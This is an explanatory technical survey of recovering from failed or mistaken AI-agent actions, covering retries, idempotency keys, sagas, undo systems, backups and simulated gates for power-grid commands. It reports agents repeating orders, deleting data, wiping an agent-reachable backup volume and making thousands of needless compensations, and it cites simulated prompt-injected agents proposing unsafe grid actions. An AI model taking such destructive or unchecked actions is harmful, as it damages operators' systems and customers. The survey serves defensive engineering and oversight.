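Trofimov and Novikov studied partial failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, payment and messaging apps for which agents write code. They replayed 200 cases in which a block of code had failed after making at least one write, and compared the database before and after. In 30 of the 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, the agent's next steps did harm. Adjusted for how they drew the sample, the rate was about 25% (95% interval 16% to 34%). The agents had repaired none of this harm by the end of the run.

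In two-thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent repeated an action, such as placing an order. In the others, agents deleted data or made a new, wrong write. One model emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the task began. Idempotency keys can't prevent these other errors, because the wrong action isn't a repeat of an earlier one. Most of the runs came from older or small models, and almost all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, so the rate for current models on infrastructure could be quite different.

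A better tool can make a partly completed job easier to finish. Suppose a tool is updating ten servers and fails after six. If it returns only "error", the agent has to investigate or start again, but if it lists each server as updated, not updated or unknown, the agent can see which ones still need updating or checking. The tool could also accept one key for the whole batch and resume where it stopped when the agent retries with the same key, which is how the keys in LIMBO eliminated duplicates in half-finished batches. A database can often undo the whole batch if one part fails, but a tool that restarts physical servers can't.

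### Which errors allow a retry

Liu and colleagues give a rule for when a retry is justified. Let $W$ be the set of situations that fit everything the caller knows, and let $K$ mean that a valid key protects the retry. Then

$$\text{a retry is justified} \iff K \ \text{ or, for every } w \in W,\ \text{the first attempt has ended without effect in } w.$$

Liu and colleagues count a retry that breaks this rule as unjustified, even if it turns out well because the first request was lost. The caller couldn't rule out other situations in which the same decision would have caused a duplicate.

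Applied to the errors that tools commonly return, the rule gives the following responses:

| Reply | What the caller knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid argument or missing permission | The action did not run, and the same call will fail again | Correct the call or stop |
| Rate limit reached | The action did not run, but may run later | Wait for the stated time, then retry |
| Service unavailable | The action did not run, if the tool guarantees this | Retry after a growing delay; without the guarantee, treat it as a timeout |
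| Timeout, lost connection or general server error | The outcome is unknown | Retry with the same key; without one, check after the longest possible delay, or ask a person |

*EffGen* (2026) describes an agent-building framework that applies part of this rule in code. The framework retries after rate limits and temporary faults, but never after invalid requests or failed logins. Agents in LIMBO also handled plain refusals well, with duplicates in 0.4% of episodes. They did worse with general server errors. When a write had run but returned such an error, the six strongest models repeated it 8% of the time, and the two weaker ones 47% of the time.

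*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) shows that treating all errors alike can lead to duplicated actions or unfinished requests. The tests used scripted requests, without a language model, and two suppliers of the same service. A program that tried the next supplier after every error duplicated the action in all 150 cases where the first supplier had already acted. A program that stopped after every error completed none of the 50 requests that the first supplier had refused. A third program, which tried the next supplier only after a definite refusal, completed all 50 of those requests and never caused a duplicate at the second supplier. However, it also stopped after timeouts where nothing had happened and a retry would have been safe.

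Tools could remove much of this guesswork by stating in each error whether the action ran, did not run or may have run. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what else a service should declare: how long its keys last, what a status query covers and how out of date its answer may be, how late an accepted request can still take effect, and whether a reply means "finished" or only "received".

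Zhu and colleagues gave this information to a planning program that advised two language models on what to do next. The models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with its advice and 9 without it. The planner also had a full list of the ways each service could fail, which real operators don't have. Such a planner may not be necessary, since three simpler sets of rules completed as many tasks as the planner, 28 of 37, in a separate test without language models.

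A tool for slow actions, such as deployments, can avoid many timeouts by returning an identifier at once and letting the agent ask for the status later. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now has an extension for long-running work. The reply with the identifier can also get lost, so the caller still needs to send an idempotency key.

### Retry storms and circuit breakers

Even safe retries can do harm if there are too many of them. Suppose a service can handle 1,200 requests a second and normally receives 1,000. A short fault makes every request fail, and each caller retries up to three times. The service may now receive 4,000 requests a second. It can't keep up even after the fault ends, so requests continue to time out and cause more retries.

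Engineers call this a retry storm. It is a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as one whose effects persist after the original cause is gone. AWS's server management software got stuck in a similar loop during the outage of October 2025.

Agents add another layer that can retry. If the client library, the harness and the model each try up to four times, one action can produce $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ requests, so only one layer should handle retries.

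The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, in which each delay is random and its upper limit doubles after every failure. If $b$ is the first limit and $c$ the highest one allowed, the delay before retry $k$, counting from zero, is

$$w_k = \text{random}\big(0,\ \min(c,\ b \cdot 2^k)\big).$$

If the wait limit starts at one second and doubles with each retry, the fourth retry comes after a random wait of up to eight seconds. Doubling the limit reduces the load, and randomizing the wait stops callers that failed together from retrying together.

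*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes what happened when one model provider failed and 100 simultaneous requests switched to another that accepted only 15 a minute. Retrying at fixed intervals, such as every two seconds, kept exhausting the limit and crashed the program that forwarded the requests. After a change to backoff with jitter, 750 test runs finished without a dropped connection. Backoff doesn't add capacity, though, so 100 requests at 15 a minute still need almost seven minutes.

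A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing tool. It is "closed" in normal operation and lets calls through. After too many failures it "opens" and rejects calls immediately. After a pause it becomes "half-open" and lets a few calls through as a test, then closes if they succeed or opens again if they fail. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives the example of opening the breaker when half of all calls fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, and testing again after 30 seconds. Test calls should be reads where possible, because a write could time out and leave another unknown outcome.

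AWS also recommends falling back first to a second tool, then to a reduced service, and finally to a person. This works well for reads. But after a write with an unknown outcome, switching to a second tool can cause the kind of duplicate that Waghmare and Sufi found in every such case. A circuit breaker doesn't remove this danger, because writes that timed out before it opened may still take effect.

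### When the agent itself restarts

The agent's own program can also stop in the middle of a call. It usually runs in a container, a packaged program that the hosting platform may stop or replace at any time, for example to install an update. If the only record of unfinished work was in the program's memory, the new copy will have no record of the deployment request that the old one sent a minute earlier.

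*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a widely used framework. Of the 265 that needed to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4%) would lose it in an ordinary restart. Of the 61 that ran agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume interrupted work. Among the 56 that paused for human approval, 23 would lose the paused task in a restart.

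Mastouri and colleagues based these counts on the systems' code, then ran 12 of the systems to test their predictions. Of 16 predicted failures, 14 occurred. The systems are public projects, some of them small, so companies that run critical infrastructure may do better.

An agent that restarts from saved progress can still repeat an action. When LangGraph resumes a task, it reruns the interrupted step, including any tool call the step had already made. Waghmare and Sufi tested protections against this by stopping a program just after a supplier's service had acted but before it replied. A program that kept its records only in memory chose a different supplier after the restart and duplicated the action every time. One that saved its records to disk went back to the original supplier, but still duplicated the action if that supplier didn't recognise repeated requests. The program avoided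 duplicates only when it saved its records to disk and the supplier recognised repeats.

The harness therefore needs a log outside its own memory. Before it sends a write, it saves the action, its arguments and its key, then marks the entry as sent. When a reply arrives, it saves the result. After a restart, each action falls into one of four cases:

- If there is no entry, the harness never sent the request.
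- If there is an entry without the "sent" mark, the harness can safely send or cancel the request.
- If the entry has the mark but no result, the outcome is unknown, and the harness asks the service about that key.
- If the entry has a result, the harness returns it to the model without another call.

The third case requires the most discipline. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, states that a missing reply, a timeout or a crashed process never proves that an action did not run.

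Xu measured how much each part of such a system contributes, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. The trials replayed recorded model responses and deliberately caused crashes and other faults. The full system duplicated none of 200 actions after a crash or a repeated request, while simpler ones duplicated 117. When Xu removed only the step that checks with the service what happened, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, the system could no longer determine whether the action had taken place. Keys prevent a second deployment, but the agent also needs to find out whether the first one happened before deciding what to do next.

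The log should include the model's outputs as well as its tool calls. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that rerunning a task produces a different output. A new agent that starts from the original alarm might choose to restart the booking service while the earlier agent's rollback is still under way. With the log, it can continue the earlier agent's plan instead.

These protections slowed Xu's system from 319 to about 42 actions a second on Linux, which matters little for an agent that spends seconds on each decision. A failure of the log itself is a harder problem. Xu's system did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so it left the action unresolved in 75 of 100 trials with a storage fault. Operators have to decide in advance whether a tool should stop when the log fails or carry on without a record.

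## Which actions can be undone, and how?

After an agent confirms that an action took place, it may find that the action was a mistake. Whether and how it can be undone depends on the action and on what someone saved or arranged beforehand.

### Three classes of action

An operator can undo some actions by restoring a saved state, such as a service's previous settings. Others need a compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund. The rest are irreversible.

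| Action | Class | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the number of running copies of a service | Restorable | Set the old number again | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Delete a database after saving a full copy | Restorable | Load the copy | The interruption, and any changes made after the copy |
| Rent an extra server | Compensation | Cancel the rental | The charge for the time used |
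| Charge a customer twice | Compensation | Refund one payment | Two entries on the customer's statement |
| Page an engineer at night | Irreversible | None | The interrupted sleep |
| Cut power to a district | Irreversible | None; closing the breaker only ends the outage | Everything that stopped while the power was off |

An action's class depends partly on preparation. For example, deleting a database is irreversible if nobody has a copy. One command can also have effects in several classes. Rolling back the booking service restores the earlier software, but it doesn't recall the wrong confirmations the faulty version sent to passengers.

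### Sagas and failed compensations

A long job may combine several kinds of action, and it can fail in the middle. A saga splits the job into steps and pairs each step with a compensation. Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicFaaS*, trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. If $T_i$ is a step, $C_i$ is its compensation and step $k+1$ fails, the system runs

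$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_k,\ C_k,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

Suppose an agent is moving the booking service to a larger database server. It rents the server, opens the firewall to the server's address and then fails to redirect the traffic. The saga closes the firewall to that address and then cancels the rental. If it cancelled the rental first, the firewall would briefly admit traffic from an address that the supplier might already have given to someone else.

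A saga gives weaker guarantees than a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no lasting change. Other programs can see and use the effects of each step until its compensation runs. The compensation also restores only a state equivalent to the original, and nothing guarantees that it is written correctly.

A compensation is a tool call, so it can time out, lack permission or depend on a service that is down. If each of $k$ compensations works independently with probability $q$, they all work with probability $q^k$. With ten compensations at 99% each, all of them succeed only about 90% of the time. Real failures are rarely independent, because the outage that stopped the job may also stop the compensations.

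The program that should run the compensations can fail too. Heisterberg and colleagues tested this with a trip-booking program that calls simulated outside services, takes a payment and sends a confirmation e-mail. They made one call at a time fail, either by having the service refuse it or by killing the program. After a refusal, a saga written inside the program reversed the earlier bookings but couldn't recall a sent e-mail. When they killed the program, the saga stopped too and reversed nothing.

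Their own system left no effects behind in any of these tests. It records every outgoing call in a log outside the program before passing the call on, and a separate program runs the reversals. It also holds back the e-mail until everything else has succeeded. Delaying an irreversible step works only if the rest of the job doesn't need the reply. Recording added about one millisecond to each call, but under heavy load the system handled 300 requests a second instead of 500.

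Some compensations still fail in this design. If the program crashes during a booking request, the log may lack the number needed to cancel the booking. The system then reports the case to a person, as it does when a compensation fails repeatedly.

### Saving what the reversal needs

To reverse a deletion, a tool must save the data before it deletes anything. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build this into every write tool. CoAgent is a program that sits between several agents and the system they all change. Each of its write tools has three parts:

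- `prepare` runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the reversal will need.
- `exec` makes the change.
- `reverse` is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state.

The command `DROP DATABASE foo`, for example, deletes a database. `prepare` writes the database's structure and all its rows to a temporary directory, `exec` deletes the database, and `reverse` rebuilds it from the saved copy. CoAgent can run `reverse` at any time without calling a model.

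Copying data before deleting it takes storage and time, sometimes hours for a large database. A booking that arrives after the copy but before the deletion would also be lost, unless `prepare` stops new bookings first.

CoAgent gives its agents a fixed order when they start, and it sometimes has to undo a later agent's change so that an earlier agent's change can go first. It can't undo an irreversible call, such as a payment or an e-mail to an outsider, so it refuses such a call until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This rule doesn't check whether a payment is correct, so an operator would still need a gate for that.

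Writing three parts for every tool is laborious, so Lyu and colleagues had another agent do it, one that could read the system but not change it. Over 71 tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, it built 12 write tools, all with runnable `reverse` scripts. Kubernetes is a favourable case because it stores a description of each service's desired state, which a tool can save and reapply. A script that runs may still restore the wrong thing, so an operator should test each one before relying on it.

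CoAgent deletes the saved copies when the agent's session ends successfully, so its undo can reverse a mistake while the agents are working, but not one that an engineer discovers the next morning.

### Undo and retry in Stratus

Undo also lets an agent try a repair without being sure that it will work. Stratus, the agent with the highest repair rate in the SREGym tests, relies on this. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define a severity for each state $s$ of the system:

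$$\mu(s) = w_1\,|A| + w_2\,|V| + w_3\,|L|.$$

Here $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service commitments and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines. The operator chooses the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. A complete crash has infinite severity.

Before each repair attempt, Stratus records the state $s_{\text{pre}}$. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, which lead to the state $s_{\text{post}}$. Stratus keeps the changes only if the system has not crashed and

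$$\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}}).$$

Otherwise it reverses the commands one by one, starting with the last, and the agent tries something else. Only one agent at a time may make changes.

Stratus compares severity at the end of the attempt because a good repair can make things worse for a while. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while the service is off and then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so Stratus undoes the change and returns the severity to 15.

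Stratus rejects commands that can't be undone or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of undo on 13 repair problems, using the model GPT-4o. With both undo and retries, Stratus solved nine. With retries but no undo it solved three, and with a single attempt it solved two. Retrying without undo also took longer, about 20 minutes per problem instead of 14. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, which was often worse than the original fault. The sample is small. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might need fewer attempts.

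If every undo is exact, the rule guarantees that no completed attempt leaves the system worse than before by this measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo for every change is not yet possible in practice. Their proof also excludes faults that get worse on their own. The measure covers only what the operator monitors, so a change that silently corrupts old records could pass. And when an attempt raises the severity to 30, customers experience that state even if Stratus reverses it minutes later.

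### Should the model work out its own recovery?

Stratus and CoAgent leave the reversal to ordinary code. The alternative is to tell the model what went wrong and let it work out how to reverse it. Evidence on either approach is limited. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

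*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents recover when they have no reverse actions. Each agent did every task twice under otherwise the same conditions, once without a fault and once with one. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task anyway. The main test ran two small Llama models on 12 tasks, such as switching traffic to a new version of a service. In each faulty run, a change succeeded but the confirmation got lost.

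The agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 runs that had no fault (83.5%). They recovered in 1,124 of the 2,406 matching runs with a fault (46.7%). Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of their runs without a fault but recovered only 21.5% of the time when the program around them only repeated failed calls. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the newer models recover less well, but they clearly still show a gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

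Recovery was hardest when the fault interrupted a change halfway. Sah and colleagues tested this on four tasks with the two newer models. Repeating the call never led to recovery, with or without idempotency keys, and neither did keeping a local record of past calls. Checking the system before repeating a call succeeded in 80 of 309 cases, all of them in the traffic-switching task. There, the check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to redirect the traffic. Checking did not help in another task, where an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

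UndoBench does not compare these results with those of undo methods. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because the tasks had no registered reverse actions, and saved snapshots because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service.

In *Robust Agent Compensation*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe RAC, a system that logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order and reports its actions to the model.

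They compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, in which a model plans the whole job and its compensations in advance. Three of the tasks included failures that the instructions did not mention. Machines broke down temporarily in the first and permanently in the second. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the last booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. Each system attempted each task three times.

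| System | Successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC had a large advantage with the weaker model, but with the stronger one it did no better than the agent with instructions. With GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every run of the flight task, the one that most needed a rollback. Nine runs per system are too few for firm conclusions.

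The comparison also doesn't show how much registering reverse actions in advance helps, because in these runs RAC used the model to identify which tool would reverse each call. When Perera and colleagues specified the reverse actions by hand, RAC succeeded in all six runs of the two machine tasks, but they report no such result for the flights.

The better reasons to register a reverse action are practical. After a database is deleted, no model can work out what was in it, so something must save the data first. People can test a registered action before an incident, and a separate program can run it even if the agent has crashed. A model is more useful for judging whether to undo at all. In the traffic-switching task, finishing the switch was better than reversing it, and a rule that always rolls back would have removed a working service. CoAgent combines the two approaches by having a model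 write the reverse script beforehand and ordinary code run it.

A model that decides for itself when to undo actions can also undo too many. In one run without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the original might behave differently. Even so, every compensation is a write call, and on a live system it needs the same caps on rate and quantity as any other write call.

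The systems also differ in what they do when a call has no known reverse action. Stratus refuses the call. RAC treats the tool as having no side effects, because raising an error would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text. That assumption is dangerous on infrastructure, where the tool might delete a volume. A tool's contract could instead name the tool's reverse action or state that none exists. Perera and colleagues propose adding a label, `x-compensation-tool`, to the Model Context Protocol to name the tool that reverses a call.

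### What undo cannot reach

Even a perfect reversal affects only the system that the tool controls. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong company, deleting the sender's copy leaves the other company's copy intact. If it leaks a password, the operator can replace the password but can't find out with certainty who used it before then. The operator can correct a false outage warning, but some people will already have acted on it. Closing a breaker after a power cut restores the supply but doesn't save a batch that spoiled in a factory during the cut.

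Undoing a change may also break other work that depends on it. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command shell that people operate in ordinary language, gives the example of two software packages, the second of which needs the first. Removing only the first breaks the second. The shell would save the old version of every changed file and compare version numbers before an undo, to warn the user if another operation had changed the file since. This wouldn't catch the problem with the packages, because installing the second doesn't alter the first. To detect such dependencies, the shell would also have to track what each program reads.

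Lyu and colleagues observed a similar problem on a live test cluster. One agent was replacing a faulty version of a service while another was setting up a trial copy of the same service. The second agent read the version number before the repair, so it built its copy from the faulty version. Both agents reported success. With CoAgent's protection, the second agent received a notice that the version had changed and corrected its copy with a single command. Undoing and repeating all its work would have taken over four times as long.

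*DART* (2026) studies how to roll back one failed step while keeping later work. It concludes that the system needs both saved checkpoints and an explicit rule for which rollbacks are acceptable.

Time limits and costs restrict undo further. Gyawali and colleagues point out that a service may accept a reversal only for a certain period, or may reverse an action but keep the payment. They propose that each service return its deadline with its reply. If the steps of a job have undo deadlines $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the whole job is reversible only until

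$$D = \min(d_1, \dots, d_n).$$

If a supplier lets a customer cancel a server order within 24 hours and restore a deleted volume within 48, an agent that orders a server and deletes a volume at the same time has 24 hours to reverse the whole job.

### Backups outside the agent's reach

Backups are for the cases in which a tool's own undo fails or nobody notices the mistake in time. They help only if the same event can't destroy both the original and the copy:

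$$P(\text{both lost}) = P(\text{original lost}) \times P(\text{backup lost} \mid \text{original lost}).$$

At PocketOS, the second factor was close to one for the backups the company knew about, because they were stored in the volume that the agent deleted. A live replica has a similar weakness, because it repeats a deletion within seconds.

Backups therefore need their own credential. If the agent's credential can delete backups, one wrong call by the agent or one person with a stolen token could remove them all. The backup program should be able to add new copies but not overwrite or delete old ones, and deletion should require a separate credential that no agent can read. The operator also has to keep old copies for longer than it might take to notice a fault. If an agent has been corrupting records for three weeks and the operator keeps only two weeks of daily backups, every copy contains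 damaged data.

Backups also need to be kept where a failure that destroys the original won't destroy them too. A copy on another disk survives a broken disk but not a fire in the building, and a copy in another building may still disappear if the supplier closes the customer's account. For the most important data, operators can keep a copy in a different account or region, or with a different supplier. They must also keep the keys that decrypt the backups somewhere that would survive the loss of the main system.

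A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or unreadable, or may need a program that no longer exists. To rehearse a restore, engineers load the backup into an isolated system, start the application, compare the number of records with the original and try a few real tasks, such as finding a booking. They also measure how long the restore takes. Copying alone takes almost 14 hours for ten terabytes at 200 megabytes a second, which may be longer than an airline can manage without its bookings.

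Restoring a backup is also a write action that can do harm. Loading last night's copy over a damaged database erases every booking made since, including those that were still intact. It is safer to restore the copy into a new database, recover the newer bookings from the damaged one, and only then redirect traffic. Payments made and messages sent since the backup will still exist outside the database, so someone has to compare them with the restored records.

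## How can an action on physical equipment be checked before it takes effect?

No backup can restore a burnt-out transformer, so a check has to stop a harmful command before it takes effect. Checking permissions and argument format is not enough, because the command's effect depends on the physics of the system.

### A valid command that overloads a grid

Suppose a small grid has three buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Three identical lines join bus 1 to bus 2, bus 2 to bus 3, and bus 1 directly to bus 3. A power station feeds 90 MW into bus 1, and a town draws 90 MW from bus 3. Each line can carry at most 70 MW.

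Nobody chooses the power's route. It divides between the two paths according to their reactance, which measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current. In the approximation that engineers commonly use, the flow from bus $i$ to bus $j$ is

$$f_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x},$$

where $\theta$ is the phase angle of the voltage at each bus and $x$ is the line's reactance. The path through bus 2 consists of two lines in a row, so it has twice the reactance and carries half as much power. The direct line carries 60 MW and the longer path 30 MW, which leaves all three lines within their limit.

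An agent reads a maintenance order and sends the command `open_line(line: "1-3")`. The line exists, the agent has permission to switch it, and the argument matches the schema. But opening this direct line sends all 90 MW through bus 2, overloading both lines on that path by 20 MW each. They heat up until automatic protection disconnects one of them, and the town loses its supply.

The same command would be harmless at night, when the town might need only 50 MW. A fixed list of permitted commands would treat both situations the same way, so the check has to calculate the flows.

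### Switching without a simulation

People have made this kind of mistake on a much larger grid. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kilovolt line to let a cruise ship travel down the river Ems. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the investigation report by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, found that this raised the flow on another line, between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, by more than 600 MW.

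Half an hour later that line was close to its limit, and E.ON's dispatchers had to act quickly. They connected two sections of the Landesbergen substation without first simulating the change, expecting the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes. It rose by 67 amperes instead, and protection equipment disconnected the line. Within about 20 seconds, further disconnections had split the European grid into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

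The protection at E.ON's end of the line would have acted at 3,000 amperes, but RWE's protection at the other end acted at 2,100. E.ON says its dispatchers did not know the lower figure, although RWE says it had supplied it. E.ON's own rules allowed up to 2,550 amperes for an hour. A simulation would have predicted the increase in current, but a program that compared the result only with E.ON's limits could still have approved the change.

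### Predict, compare, release

With a physical gate, the agent has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose a command. The gate copies the latest measurements into a digital twin of the grid and applies the command there. If the predicted state satisfies every limit, the gate releases the command. Otherwise, the gate blocks it and sends a person a list of the limits the command would have broken.

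Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, writes the rule as a function of the current state $x$ and the proposed action $a$:

$$G(x,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is well formed and } \hat f(x,a) \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat f(x,a)$ is the state that the twin predicts, and $S$ is the set of acceptable states. In an acceptable state, the grid is a single connected network, every line and generator is within its limits, and no more customers are cut off than the operator allows. The gate releases the command only if $G = 1$. On the three-bus grid, the twin predicts that opening the direct line would put 90 MW on two lines that can carry 70 MW, so the gate blocks the command.

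Mylonas and colleagues also used a digital twin, but their gate checks whether an operator has approved a call, whereas Rafy's checks what the command would do to the grid.

Rafy proves that no released command leads to an unacceptable state if every command passes through the gate, the equipment acts only on released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. Engineers can establish the first two conditions through credentials and wiring, but the twin's predictions are never quite exact.

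Even an exact prediction of the next state can miss a danger. Suppose the town takes 65 MW and an agent proposes raising the supply to 90 MW. The predicted flows are 60 and 30 MW, so the gate releases the command. But if lightning then disconnects the direct line, the other two lines are overloaded. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single element should not start a cascade or cut off many customers. On this grid the criterion limits the supply to 70 MW. To enforce it, a gate has to simulate the command followed by each possible failure $k$, and release the command only if

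$$\hat f_k(x,a) \in S \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In 2006, E.ON had no program that ran this analysis automatically. Its staff judged from experience that the grid would meet the criterion after they switched off the line over the Ems. UCTE names two main causes of the blackout, the violation of the criterion and the poor coordination between the companies. It does not count the mistake at Landesbergen as a cause, because the grid was already insecure.

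A prediction also goes out of date. In the eight minutes before the cascade, the flow on the Landesbergen line rose by about 130 MW, mainly because power exchanges and generation changed, as they usually do around the hour. A gate needs fresh measurements when it releases a command, and it also needs a forecast if the line will stay disconnected all night.

The checker must also process commands one at a time, because two commands that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the direct line is open, the other path carries 60 MW, and two agents each propose adding 8 MW. Either proposal alone would bring the load to 68 MW, but both would bring it to 76 MW.

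Refusing a command is safe only if the present state is safe. If a power line is already overloaded, a check that rejects every proposed fix leaves it overloaded, and the person alerted may not respond in time.

### Simple controllers behind complex ones

Control engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In the simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant while a simple, well-understood one is ready to take over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described it as a way for factories to install new control software safely even if it contained errors. The paper divided a plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and the hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational states and the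 mishap states.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the rule for a command that nobody can prove correct. The system rejects the command if it might make the plant unstable and otherwise lets it run. If $R$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe, the system releases the command only if

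$$\hat f(x,a) \in R.$$

The simplex architecture can check more than whether the next state breaks a limit. It can also check whether the system could still be brought to safety from that state. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, but no brake could stop it in time. The architecture also makes it safer to refuse a command, because a simple controller can act instead.

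The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha applies the same reasoning to people. After surgery, some patients can press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify their decisions, so the pump has to be safe whatever they do. Likewise, nobody can verify the decisions of a language model that proposes commands, so the equipment has to be safe whatever the model proposes.

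Independent safety systems add another layer of protection. A circuit breaker opens when the current is too high, whichever person or program caused it, and it needs no digital twin. Industrial standards grade such systems by how reliably they must work. But these systems protect equipment, and customers may still lose power. In 2006, each line that disconnected avoided damage from overload, but its power moved to other lines and overloaded them. A predictive gate is useful because it can keep the grid out of situations where breakers have to act.

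Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, recommend a similar division of labour. The model acts as a supervisor, changing targets and limits every few seconds or minutes. A safety filter checks each change before it takes effect. A conventional controller keeps the plant stable from one millisecond to the next, and keeps its last settings if the model fails to respond. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem of the field, so this design is sensible but does not yet have a general guarantee.

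### Cooling Google's data centres

By August 2018, Google had given an AI system direct control of cooling equipment in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system, which used neural networks trained on cooling data, not a language model. An earlier version from 2016 made recommendations for staff to carry out, but they found this too laborious.

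Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings it had low confidence in. From the rest, it chose the most efficient that met a list of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. If the AI system broke a constraint, the data centre automatically switched from AI control to a neutral state. Staff could also switch the AI system off at any time and return to the conventional rules, much as in the simplex architecture.

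The system reduced the energy needed for cooling by 12% when it started and by about 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. Google had limited it to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range later.

This is a rare report of autonomous control outside a laboratory, but it comes from the companies that built the system. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system rejected a setting or whether any unsafe setting got through. Errors in cooling are also easier to recover from than errors on a power grid. A server hall warms up over minutes, which leaves time to return to the old rules, while the cascade of 2006 was over in seconds.

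### How accurate does the twin have to be?

Rafy tested the gate on a simulated grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. A simple program proposed actions such as opening lines, changing generator output and cutting off customers, and no language model took part. In 500 trials meant to represent an agent misled by malicious text, Rafy set the program to choose an unsafe action with a probability of 84%, and it did so 421 times. Because that count follows from Rafy's setting, it isn't evidence of how often a real agent would be misled.

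With no gate, all 421 unsafe actions went through. Checking the commands' format stopped none of them, because all were well formed. A filter that searched the agent's instructions for signs of manipulation let 210 through. The physical gate let none through, blocked no safe action, and made 95% of its decisions in less than half a millisecond.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because Rafy used the same model of the grid to label actions as unsafe and to check them, so the label and the gate could not disagree. The result shows that the code applies the rule correctly. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment, in which the twin contained errors, as more important.

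| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released when the twin had customers' demand wrong | Unsafe actions released when real line ratings were lower than the twin's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand varied at random from bus to bus, up to the size shown, so they partly cancelled out. Errors in the ratings all went in the same direction, so they did more harm. On the three-bus grid, suppose the twin lists a limit of 87.5 MW for lines that can really carry only 70 MW, and the town takes 80 MW. The gate would allow the agent to open the direct line, overloading each of the other two by 10 MW.

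Operators can protect themselves with a safety margin, but it restricts normal work. If they reduced a correct limit of 70 MW by 20%, the new limit would be 56 MW. The direct line carries 60 MW on an ordinary day, so the gate would refuse any action that left the line at its usual load.

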